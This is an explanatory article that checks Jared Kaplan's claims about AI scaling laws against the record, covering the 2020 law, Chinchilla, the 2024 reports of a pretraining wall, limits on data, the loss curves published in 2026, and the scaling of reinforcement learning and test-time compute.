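# Jared Kaplan's claims that AI scaling would keep working, checked against the record

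## What Kaplan claimed and what would count against it

Jared Kaplan is a theoretical physicist and a co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, an AI company founded in 2021 that makes the Claude models. Kaplan is best known for work on scaling, which means improving an AI model by making it larger and training it on more data with more compute (calculation). In 2020 Kaplan led a study that expressed the gains from scaling as a formula. In talks and interviews up to 2025, Kaplan maintained that the gains were still coming, although several news outlets had reported in late 2024 that they were running out.

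The formula began as a forecasting tool at OpenAI, where several of Anthropic's co-founders then worked. In a conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic published, one recalls that OpenAI's safety team did the scaling work because it thought forecasting AI trends would make others take safety seriously.

### The 2020 scaling law

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it was not trained on. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. It is measured in nats, and lower is better.

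The later stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a talk at Y Combinator's AI Startup School, Kaplan (2025) showed the screen on which people in 2022 picked the better of two answers from an early Claude. Their choices served as the score. Developers now also use automatic scores, such as whether a program passes its tests. The 2020 law covers only pretraining, not RL or test-time compute, which is compute spent after training while the model works on an answer.

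Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They found that loss falls as a power law in compute:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050, with C₀ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days

A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP). The law assumes that the developer has enough data and splits the compute well between a bigger model and a longer run. Putting three budgets into it gives:

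| Compute (petaflop-days) | Predicted loss (nats per token) | Fall from the first row | Typical probability given to the right token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.66 | – | 7% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 11% | 9% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 21% | 12% |

With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss, and a hundred times removes about 21%. Halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute, since 2^(1/0.05) is 2²⁰. Diminishing returns are part of the law, so reports of them don't by themselves contradict it.

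### What Chinchilla corrected

A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model briefly or a small model for longer. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, compares model size to a telescope's aperture and the amount of data to its exposure time, since increasing either one resolves finer detail. The 2020 paper strongly favored increasing model size. For ten times the compute, it recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data.

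That advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. They then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens against 300 billion). Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Other groups have since arrived at roughly equal scaling too, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, though the best ratio shifts with data quality.

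Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the error largely to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the steps smaller as training proceeds. The 2020 team had used the same schedule length for every model and measured the loss of shorter runs partway through the schedule, when the steps were still too large. This made the shorter runs look worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. The team had also relied mostly on much smaller models.

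The power-law form survived the correction, with one addition. Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E a floor that no amount of scaling removes, because text is partly unpredictable. Only the part of the loss above E shrinks as a power law. As a model nears the floor, its total loss should therefore fall more slowly than the table above suggests, and a forecaster has to allow for that before calling a slowdown a failure.

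### When and where Kaplan made the claims

The public statements cover about two years, and their records differ a good deal in quality.

- **6 December 2023.** Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, told the US Senate's forum that developers could make AI smarter "in a predictable way" with larger models and more data. This is a signed text, so its wording is secure.
- **Early 2025.** Kaplan gave an interview to *MIT Technology Review*.
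- **1 April 2025.** Kaplan appeared on Azeem Azhar's podcast, in the episode Exponential View's *Are we ready for human-level AI by 2030?* (2025). The producers' description paraphrases Kaplan's forecast, which makes it a weaker record than a transcript.
- **8 April 2025.** Kaplan spoke at the Perimeter Institute, a physics centre in Canada. The catalogue entry for Kaplan (2025), *Human Level AI by 2030*, fixes the title and the date but gives no argument.
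- **Early June 2025.** Kaplan was on stage at TechCrunch Sessions: AI. The transcript of TechCrunch's *Anthropic's Jared Kaplan on the Future of AI Agents* (2025) is full but imperfect: a remark that it would be odd "for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" appears under the reporter's name.
- **16 June 2025.** Kaplan gave the Y Combinator talk, which also exists as a full transcript and contains the most careful version of the argument.
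- **December 2025.** Kaplan gave an interview to the *Guardian*.

Nature and Science Podcast's *Looking Back at AI Scaling with Anthropic Co-Founder Jared Kaplan* is labeled 2023 but was probably recorded around 2021. The host says the recording dates from when Kaplan was just starting at Anthropic, and Kaplan discusses GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as the most recent one. The recording shows that Kaplan held the view early, but it isn't evidence of what he thought in 2023.

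The list has no entry for November or December 2024, when the reports of a scaling wall appeared, and a search found nothing Kaplan said about them in those weeks. According to a Bloomberg passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) reproduced, Anthropic declined to comment and pointed to a podcast with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and was betting that they would continue, though he was not certain. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* records Amodei saying elsewhere that he saw no evidence of levelling off but that progress "could stop at any time". Kaplan's remarks the following June were noticeably firmer than Amodei's.

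### The argument from many orders of magnitude

At Y Combinator, Kaplan said that by 2019 he and his colleagues had seen loss follow a clean trend across many orders of magnitude in compute, data and model size. He argued that a trend that had held over so wide a range would probably hold for much longer. He compared its precision to that of trends in physics and astronomy.

As a rule of thumb, a trend that has held across eight successive factors of ten deserves some trust at the ninth. But the evidence on data was thinner than the talk suggested. Kaplan and colleagues reported that their scaling relations held across eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in model size, but only a little over two in data. Kaplan also told TechCrunch that he expected data to become a constraint eventually.

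Researchers also have no agreed explanation of why the law holds. Kaplan and his coauthors ended the 2020 paper by hoping for a theory that would do for scaling what statistical mechanics does for thermodynamics, but *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the basic question as unclear. Without a theory, researchers have only the observed trend to judge where it will stop.

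The 2020 paper predicted that its own scaling laws would break down, which Kaplan's later talks leave out. It noted that loss must level off somewhere, since language is not fully predictable. It also found that two of its equations would eventually conflict. If data grew as slowly as the paper recommended, the compute law would predict a lower loss than that much data could support. The paper put this point near 10⁴ petaflop-days, or about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text.

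Gopher's training used 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, well inside that range, and Chinchilla did clearly better with the same compute. The collision depended on data growing only as about the 0.26 power of compute. If data instead grows as the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues advised, the 2020 paper's data exponent implies that loss falls as the 0.048 power of compute (0.095 × 0.5), almost as fast as the 0.050 power in the compute law. In hindsight, the predicted limit seems to have come mostly from the bad advice on data.

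### Is the claim falsifiable?

That episode helps explain the most awkward passage in the Y Combinator talk. The interviewer asked what empirical sign would convince Kaplan that the curve was changing. Kaplan called it a hard question and did not name a sign. He mostly uses scaling laws to diagnose whether a training run is broken, so he would first suspect the architecture, a hidden bottleneck or the numerical precision of the calculations. It would take a lot to convince him that the curve itself was changing, because so often in the previous five years, when scaling seemed broken, "it was because we were doing it wrong".

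Taken literally, this means no evidence could refute the law, because any departure of the loss from the curve would count as somebody's mistake. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus made a related complaint to Time, in *Is AI Progress Slowing Down*. He said the companies had taken these regularities for mathematical laws and made predictions from them that the systems were not meeting.

Still, suspecting the training run before the scaling trend is a reasonable working habit. Training runs can go wrong in many ways, and most of them make the loss worse. An engineer who abandoned a well-measured trend at the first bad run would lose a useful alarm. But the habit is sound only if the engineer then finds the fault, fixes it, and sees the loss return to the curve drawn beforehand. Kaplan implied that this happened in the past cases, but there is no public list of them, so outsiders can't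 check how many alarms were false or whether some were never explained and then forgotten.

The Chinchilla correction is the best public case, and it supports Kaplan only in part. A fault in the training method was distorting the results, but nothing in the 2020 curves revealed it. Kaplan and colleagues had even tried different learning-rate schedules and judged that the choice made little difference to fully trained models. For two years developers trained very large models on about 300 billion tokens each, and loss kept improving smoothly while they wasted much of their compute. A clean trend can show that a method improves with scale without showing that the method is a good one, so the diagnostic is only as reliable as the baseline it depends on.

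Gwern, writing from outside the companies, argues in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* that "diminishing returns" should mean returns worse than the known power laws predict. By that test, the evidence against Kaplan's claim would be a loss that stayed above the forecast curve, after allowing for the floor, at more than one company and despite serious attempts to fix it. A single bad run or a disappointing product would not be enough.

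Testing the forecast requires a fixed curve, which is difficult to get. Lu (2026) argues in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* that the laws carry over from one training regime to the next because they describe compute abstractly, as "logical compute", leaving out most details of how the work is done. That would explain why the laws have lasted, but it also means that a company can fit a new curve after each change of method and find that every curve holds, without ever testing the old forecast. Kaplan himself told the Y Combinator audience that the "holy grail" was a better slope, so he does not treat the exponent as fixed.

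Kaplan also has a stake in whether scaling keeps working. Anthropic sells access to Claude, and Kaplan told TechCrunch that the company multiplies its supply of compute every year, spending that makes sense only if more compute keeps producing better models. Kaplan advised founders at Y Combinator to build products that don't quite work yet because the next Claude will make them work, which was both a forecast and a sales pitch. But Kaplan held this view before Anthropic existed, and conceded in the Senate statement that almost everyone who has made such grand claims for their own work has been wrong. Some doubters have a stake too. Time pointed out that Ilya Sutskever, the former OpenAI chief scientist who said gains from bigger models had plateaued, had started a company with less computing power than its rivals.

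### Three readings of "scaling works"

Kaplan moves between claims that need different evidence. The 2020 paper measured loss. In his 2023 Senate statement, he said the same work had shown how to make AI "smarter", which is a larger claim.

**Loss keeps falling as the law predicts.** This is the narrowest reading of Kaplan's claim and the only one with a formula. Measurements of pretraining loss at increasing scale can confirm or refute it. Loss that fell much faster than forecast would also depart from the law, even though lower loss is desirable.

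**More compute keeps improving capability.** Kaplan and colleagues left this open in 2020, writing that researchers still had to find out whether lower loss meant better performance on relevant tasks. Loss might fall smoothly while abilities jump suddenly, or it might fall without making models much more useful. The philosopher Toby Ord argues for the second possibility in his essay "The Scaling Paradox". *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* summarises him as arguing that the laws imply rather poor returns even if they hold, and that progress will soon stall unless something else, such as a new way of scaling, sustains it. Kaplan's claims about RL and test-time compute belong under this reading, because both use compute to improve ability without lowering the pretraining loss.

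**Released models keep improving.** This is the easiest claim to satisfy, and it concerns what customers notice. In the Senate statement, Kaplan named data, compute and better algorithms as the three main ingredients of progress. Any of them could explain why a new Claude beats the old one. A run of better releases, or a single delayed or disappointing one, is therefore weak evidence about whether the scaling law holds.

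## Pretraining, the reported wall and the limits of data

At TechCrunch Sessions in June 2025, after a year of doubts about the scaling laws, the interviewer asked Kaplan how much AI models still gained from more compute and data. Kaplan said that scaling was "continuing to pay dividends" in pretraining. He said there was enough compute and data for now, but both would eventually be constraints, "certainly data". Most of the doubts came from three news reports in November 2024.

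### The November 2024 reports

The Information, a technology news site, published the first on 9 November 2024, about Orion, the model OpenAI was building to follow GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that Orion matched GPT-4 after a fifth of its training. But some employees who tested Orion found that it improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It was better at language but not reliably better at coding. The Information attributed this partly to a shortage of good new text. OpenAI had trained Orion partly on the output of its older models, and had set up a team to work on the shortage.

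Two days later Reuters reported delays and disappointing results at several large labs that were trying to beat GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. On 13 November Bloomberg reported that Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's hopes and that the next version of Google's Gemini was not meeting internal expectations. It also reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in the Claude 3.5 family, beat the old Opus on evaluations, but by less than it should have given its size and cost.

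Apart from Sutskever, the main sources were unnamed people describing internal tests. None of the three stories gave a loss value or the compute used to train a model, so readers couldn't tell whether Orion's loss was higher than forecast or matched the forecast but the model still disappointed people.

Claude 3.5 Opus is the hardest case to interpret. Anthropic had promised it for 2024, dropped the date from its website that October, and never released it. In December the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that the model had trained well and that Anthropic was using it in-house to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because this was more profitable than selling it. Amodei contradicted the second claim in January 2025, writing that no larger or more expensive model had played any part in training Sonnet. Bloomberg's account, that the improvement was too small to justify the cost, seems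 the most likely, but none of these accounts includes the model's loss.

Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that December that the talk of a wall was true "in a very narrow sense", since larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. He thought it was false in general because developers had found new ways to use compute after pretraining. Kaplan made no such concession about pretraining when he answered TechCrunch six months later.

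By then the doubts had reached policy researchers. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable AI, just as evidence was growing that this path "may be hitting a wall".

### How much text is left

Sutskever made the best-known statement of the worry about data at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in December 2024. He compared data to a fossil fuel and said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," because compute keeps growing while there is only one internet.

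The research group Epoch AI had already estimated the supply of text in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which put the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens. Removing text too poor to be useful and allowing for good text to be used more than once gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing at their recent pace, developers would use up this stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. It would happen sooner if they trained small models on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends, which many do because small models are cheaper to run.

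Epoch has changed these dates before. Its first version, in 2022, projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026. The newer paper gave later dates because researchers had learned that carefully filtered web pages work about as well as books and encyclopedias, and that models can usefully train on the same text several times.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues tested training on repeated data in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They found that up to about four passes over the same data were nearly as good as fresh data. After that, the model learned less from each pass, and by roughly the sixteenth most of the benefit was gone. Repetition therefore increases the effective supply of data by a small multiple, enough for a few more years at the pace Epoch assumed.

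Synthetic data, meaning text that AI models generate, has no such limit on quantity, but its quality is in doubt. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of models learns only from the previous generation's output, rare material disappears and the models degrade. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the damage stays bounded if developers add synthetic text to the original human text, which is much closer to what a company would do. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check it, as in code and mathematics. For ordinary prose, it's less clear what a model can learn from its predecessor's output that it couldn't learn from the text its predecessor was trained on.

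### What became of Orion

OpenAI released Orion on 27 February 2025 under the name GPT-4.5. Altman called it giant and expensive and warned that it would not crush benchmarks. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access, put its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. GPT-4.5 lacked the kind of reasoning training that OpenAI was by then giving its other new models, so it is the best public test from those years of what a larger pretraining run could do by itself.

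The gains were real but uneven. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o, the model it was meant to improve on. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, GPT-4.5 scored 38.0% and GPT-4o scored 30.7%. The Information's sources had similarly described a model that was clearly better in some ways but only slightly better at coding.

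GPT-4.5's price was harder to justify. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, thirty times the price of GPT-4o, and withdrew the model from its API in July 2025. By then, much cheaper reasoning models were beating it at mathematics and coding.

### The loss curves of late 2026

For almost two years, outsiders could not check whether GPT-4.5 matched a scaling law's prediction. Then OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which he calls log-perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He hoped developers would adopt shared safety limits based on it. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

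The table gives some of the values. Those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the rest come from a report on both curves by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, so the table gives November rather than the September date in one sentence of the Chinese report.

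| Lab | Model | Date | Loss | Fall from the lab's first model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 8% |
| | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 9% |
| | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 12% |
| | o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 9% |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | late 2026 | 0.761 | 23% |
| | unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 26% |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
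| | Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 | 6% |
| | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 | 11% |
| | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | 20% |
| | Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 24% |
| | unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 28% |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. The figures 0.225 and 0.732 therefore don't show that Anthropic's models predict text three times better. OpenAI's test set is code from its own codebase, and code is more predictable than, say, a novel. Loss per token also depends on how a lab splits text into tokens. Longer tokens carry more information each, so a model that uses them has a higher loss per token even if it predicts the text equally well.

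GPT-4.5 (Orion) disappointed people, but a rough check suggests that its loss, about 4% below GPT-4's, was close to what a scaling law with a floor would have predicted. The 2020 power law, which has no floor, gives an 11% fall for ten times the compute, and the run failed by that standard. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, which has a floor, gives about 4% for a tenfold increase from Chinchilla's size, and nearer 2% from the compute that outsiders estimate for GPT-4. The check is rough because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to a general mix of text, while OpenAI tested on code.

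METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's curve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes data on 13 models, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or about seven times as fast. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

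The slow stretch covers the whole period of the wall reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5. After GPT-4.5, OpenAI went back to pretrained models with a higher loss and made its progress in later stages of training. So the journalists were describing a real slowdown at OpenAI, which lasted another year after their reports.

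But a flat stretch only counts against a scaling law if compute was rising during it. In *gw's Shortform*, on the discussion site LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The break in METR's plot coincides with a model codenamed Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the fast fall in 2026 happened because OpenAI was catching up, applying a backlog of ordinary improvements and unused compute in a few months. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, and is right that anyone who reads the break as a new era in AI research should rule it out first.

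Anthropic's curve fits that explanation quite well. Its loss fell fairly steadily except across three Sonnet releases from June 2024 to February 2025, when it stayed flat, probably because the three shared most of their pretraining. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that part of the contrast may come from how flat OpenAI's loss was beforehand.

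Even the milder speed-up at Anthropic depends on which models are counted. The loss fell at about 0.025 a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, and at about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview in April to the unreleased November model. If the second period is instead measured to Fable 5.2, the best released model, the loss fell by 0.013 in the seven months to November, or about 0.022 a year, which is no speed-up. Including unreleased models also makes the decline look faster, because they are plotted before their release date while every other model is plotted on it. Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's unreleased model out of their fit.

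Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz disagrees, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. He also notes that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not be adjusted for this. The test also contains only code, so a lab that adds more code to its training data will lower its loss on the test even if the model improves at nothing else. These problems would not easily produce a fall from 0.90 to 0.76, but they could well change how sharp the break looks.

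### Better methods or larger runs

If compute grows by a steady factor each year, a fixed scaling law predicts no speed-up: the loss should fall by a steady percentage each year, or by less as it nears its floor. Cutting the loss from 0.90 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take about thirty times the compute under the 2020 law, and more if there is a floor. OpenAI may have used much larger runs in 2026, but Pachocki's curve plots loss against dates, so it can't show how much of the fall came from larger runs.

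On the day Kaplan published the curve, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the second author of the 2020 scaling paper, wrote that people often overestimate the compute behind Claude. According to 机器之心, McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that many had used much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that the total covers RL as well as pretraining.

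That number is surprisingly small. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so if Karpathy's factor of ten is right, GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10²⁶. Most of the Claude models of 2026 would then have used less than half the compute of the model whose weak results started the talk of a wall. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied to backslashN that because the statement covers only "most" models, Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest, could have used more. Those two model lines also account for most of the low points on the 2026 part of the curve, so larger runs probably helped lower it.

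The small runs also help explain why the data shortage has not yet stopped anyone. Training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, by the usual approximation. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of Epoch's estimated stock. The same run needs about 32 trillion at 60 tokens per parameter, Nesov's revised guess for Anthropic's Opus models. Epoch's projected window for running out of data opened in 2026, but the projection assumed that training sets would keep growing quickly. If better methods let developers stay at the frontier without larger runs, Kaplan's "certainly data" could remain true for years without mattering much.

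According to a summary by 机器之心, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capability, so much so that a model's loss is now a much better guide to its ability than its total training compute. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on one run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

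Whether this still counts as scaling depends on how one defines the word. The 2020 law holds the method fixed, so a fall in loss that comes from a better method doesn't confirm it. Researchers also use a measure called effective compute, which treats a method that halves the compute needed for a given loss as a doubling of compute. This measure is useful for forecasting, but it counts any fall in loss as scaling, so it can't be evidence for Kaplan's original argument that the same trend would continue.

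Kaplan's claim to TechCrunch that pretraining was still producing gains was looser than the scaling law, and it holds up better. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic's loss fell by slightly more than 0.012 between mid-2024 and mid-2025, about the same as the gap between Fable 5.2 and the unreleased November model. So pretraining was still improving Anthropic's models when Kaplan said it was, even though OpenAI's main line of models barely improved. Kaplan could see Anthropic's curve, which his audience had no access to. His stronger statement in the same answer, that pretraining still showed clean scaling laws, has not been tested publicly. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's figures as proof that the plateau never existed, which overstates the progress made before 2026. But he also asks for the right test, the same plot with training FLOP in place of dates. Neither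 lab has published one.

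## Reinforcement learning and test-time compute

Kaplan was more enthusiastic about RL than about pretraining when he spoke to TechCrunch in June 2025. He called RL "much less fully tapped" and said the previous five or six years had produced a lot of evidence of "clean log-linear scaling with compute in RL". Log-linear means that every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount to a model's score. He made a more modest claim about test-time compute, saying that a model can give better answers to hard problems when it uses more compute to answer them. He added that reasoning could help with hard problems even when the pretrained model wasn't at the frontier.

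"Less fully tapped" was a safe description of RL compute budgets. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the RL compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. RL at that level could grow about 27-fold before it matched pretraining compute. It is harder to establish whether the extra compute would keep producing log-linear gains.

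### The Hex experiment

The evidence Kaplan showed at Y Combinator later that month came from a study of the board game Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method that learns a game entirely by playing against itself. The neural networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play each other in about 700 million games to give them ratings in Elo, the scale chess uses for relative strength.

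On every board size, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo until the agents reached perfect play. By the usual Elo formula, a player with a 500-point lead wins about 95% of games.

An AlphaZero agent also uses compute when it plays, because it searches possible continuations before each move. Jones varied the size of that search and found that ten times more training compute could replace about fifteen times more search. Jones credits Kaplan in a footnote with suggesting this part of the study, so Kaplan was interested in trading training compute for test-time compute three years before the first reasoning models.

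The "remarkable straight lines" that Kaplan described appear in Jones's study only if one takes the best agent at each level of compute, which means moving to larger networks as compute grows. Each individual training run followed an S-curve, in which the agent played randomly for a while, improved quickly and then levelled off.

Hex is good evidence that RL can scale smoothly. Jones had wondered whether performance would jump when an agent discovered some key insight. It didn't, though he warned that this might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. Neumann and Gros found comparable scaling in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago, in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024).

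The Hex result is much weaker evidence about language models. In Hex, the rules decide who won, and self-play provides unlimited opponents at the right level. A developer training a language model has to find or build the tasks and then score the answers. Kaplan told the same audience that this is easy for code that must pass tests and much harder for jokes, poems or taste in research. The Hex agents also started untrained, while RL on a language model builds on what the model learned in pretraining. So there is no reason to expect the slope or the fifteen-to-ten exchange rate to be the same for language models.

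### What the reasoning models showed

OpenAI supplied more direct evidence in September 2024 with o1, the first widely used reasoning model. When such models are trained with reinforcement learning, a program scores their final answers, and they gradually learn to write long chains of reasoning in which they check their steps and abandon approaches that fail.

The table gives the scores the developers reported on two tests. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

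| Model | Date | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12% | 51% |
| o1 | September 2024 | 74% | 77% |
| o3, as announced | December 2024 | 97% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 80% | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | February 2025 | 23% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | February 2025 | 61% | 78% |

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was different and scored slightly lower, at 92% and 83%. The gains were still very large for one year, and they began just before the press reported that scaling had hit a wall.

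DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, ran the most informative training experiment. To make R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, it applied RL to a pretrained model without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Since the pretrained model was the same throughout, better pretraining can't explain the gain. But the model's answers also grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training, so it was using far more test-time compute by the end.

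Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows the effect of test-time compute more directly, because Anthropic let users turn long reasoning on or off in the same model. Turning it on added 38 points on AIME and 10 on GPQA Diamond. This fits Kaplan's claim that extra compute helps most on hard problems, at least for those that benefit from working through many steps.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

In December 2026 Kaplan set pretraining loss beside a broader measure of ability. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. On Epoch's public scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. 机器之心 reports these values:

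| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of that gain to RL. This is surely right, although the scores can't separate the effect of RL from that of the longer answers it makes possible. The Claude scores suggest the same. Claude 3.6 gained only about 3 points over 3.5, while 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, gained nearly 8 more.

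GPT-4.5 is the most useful comparison. Its lower loss helped, since it scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o without reasoning training. But o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with no improvement in loss, and o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Kaplan had described this kind of model at TechCrunch, one that was better at solving problems despite being weaker as a pretrained model.

Kaplan used these numbers to argue against the shared limits that Pachocki had proposed. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Faisal reports that Kaplan treats loss as a rough guide to a model's minimum abilities, not its maximum. Loss alone doesn't show how much further RL will take the model.

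Kaplan had a reason to pick examples that make loss look bad, but the examples seem sound. The OpenAI losses come from OpenAI itself, and Epoch AI's public index (ECI) gives o1 and o3 scores of 142.7 and 147.1, nearly the same as in Anthropic's version. The opposite mismatch has also occurred. When OpenAI's loss began falling several times faster in 2026, METR saw no comparable acceleration in ECI, according to 机器之心. Loss is still a good measure of pretraining, and over several years it has fallen as ability has risen, but it stopped being a good summary of progress once RL became a large part of training.

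There were also practical limits on how fast RL could grow. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less total compute by post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI says OpenAI didn't give GPT-4.5 itself much more RL and other post-training because scaling these up takes a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and a lot of high-quality training tasks, which people have to design and collect.

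### Ord's objection

In October 2025, Toby Ord made the strongest case against relying on RL, using two charts OpenAI had published with o1. One showed how the AIME score rose with test-time compute, and the other showed how it rose with RL compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord worked out that each axis covered roughly a hundredfold range. Over that range, the score rose from about 20% to 80% with test-time compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with RL compute.

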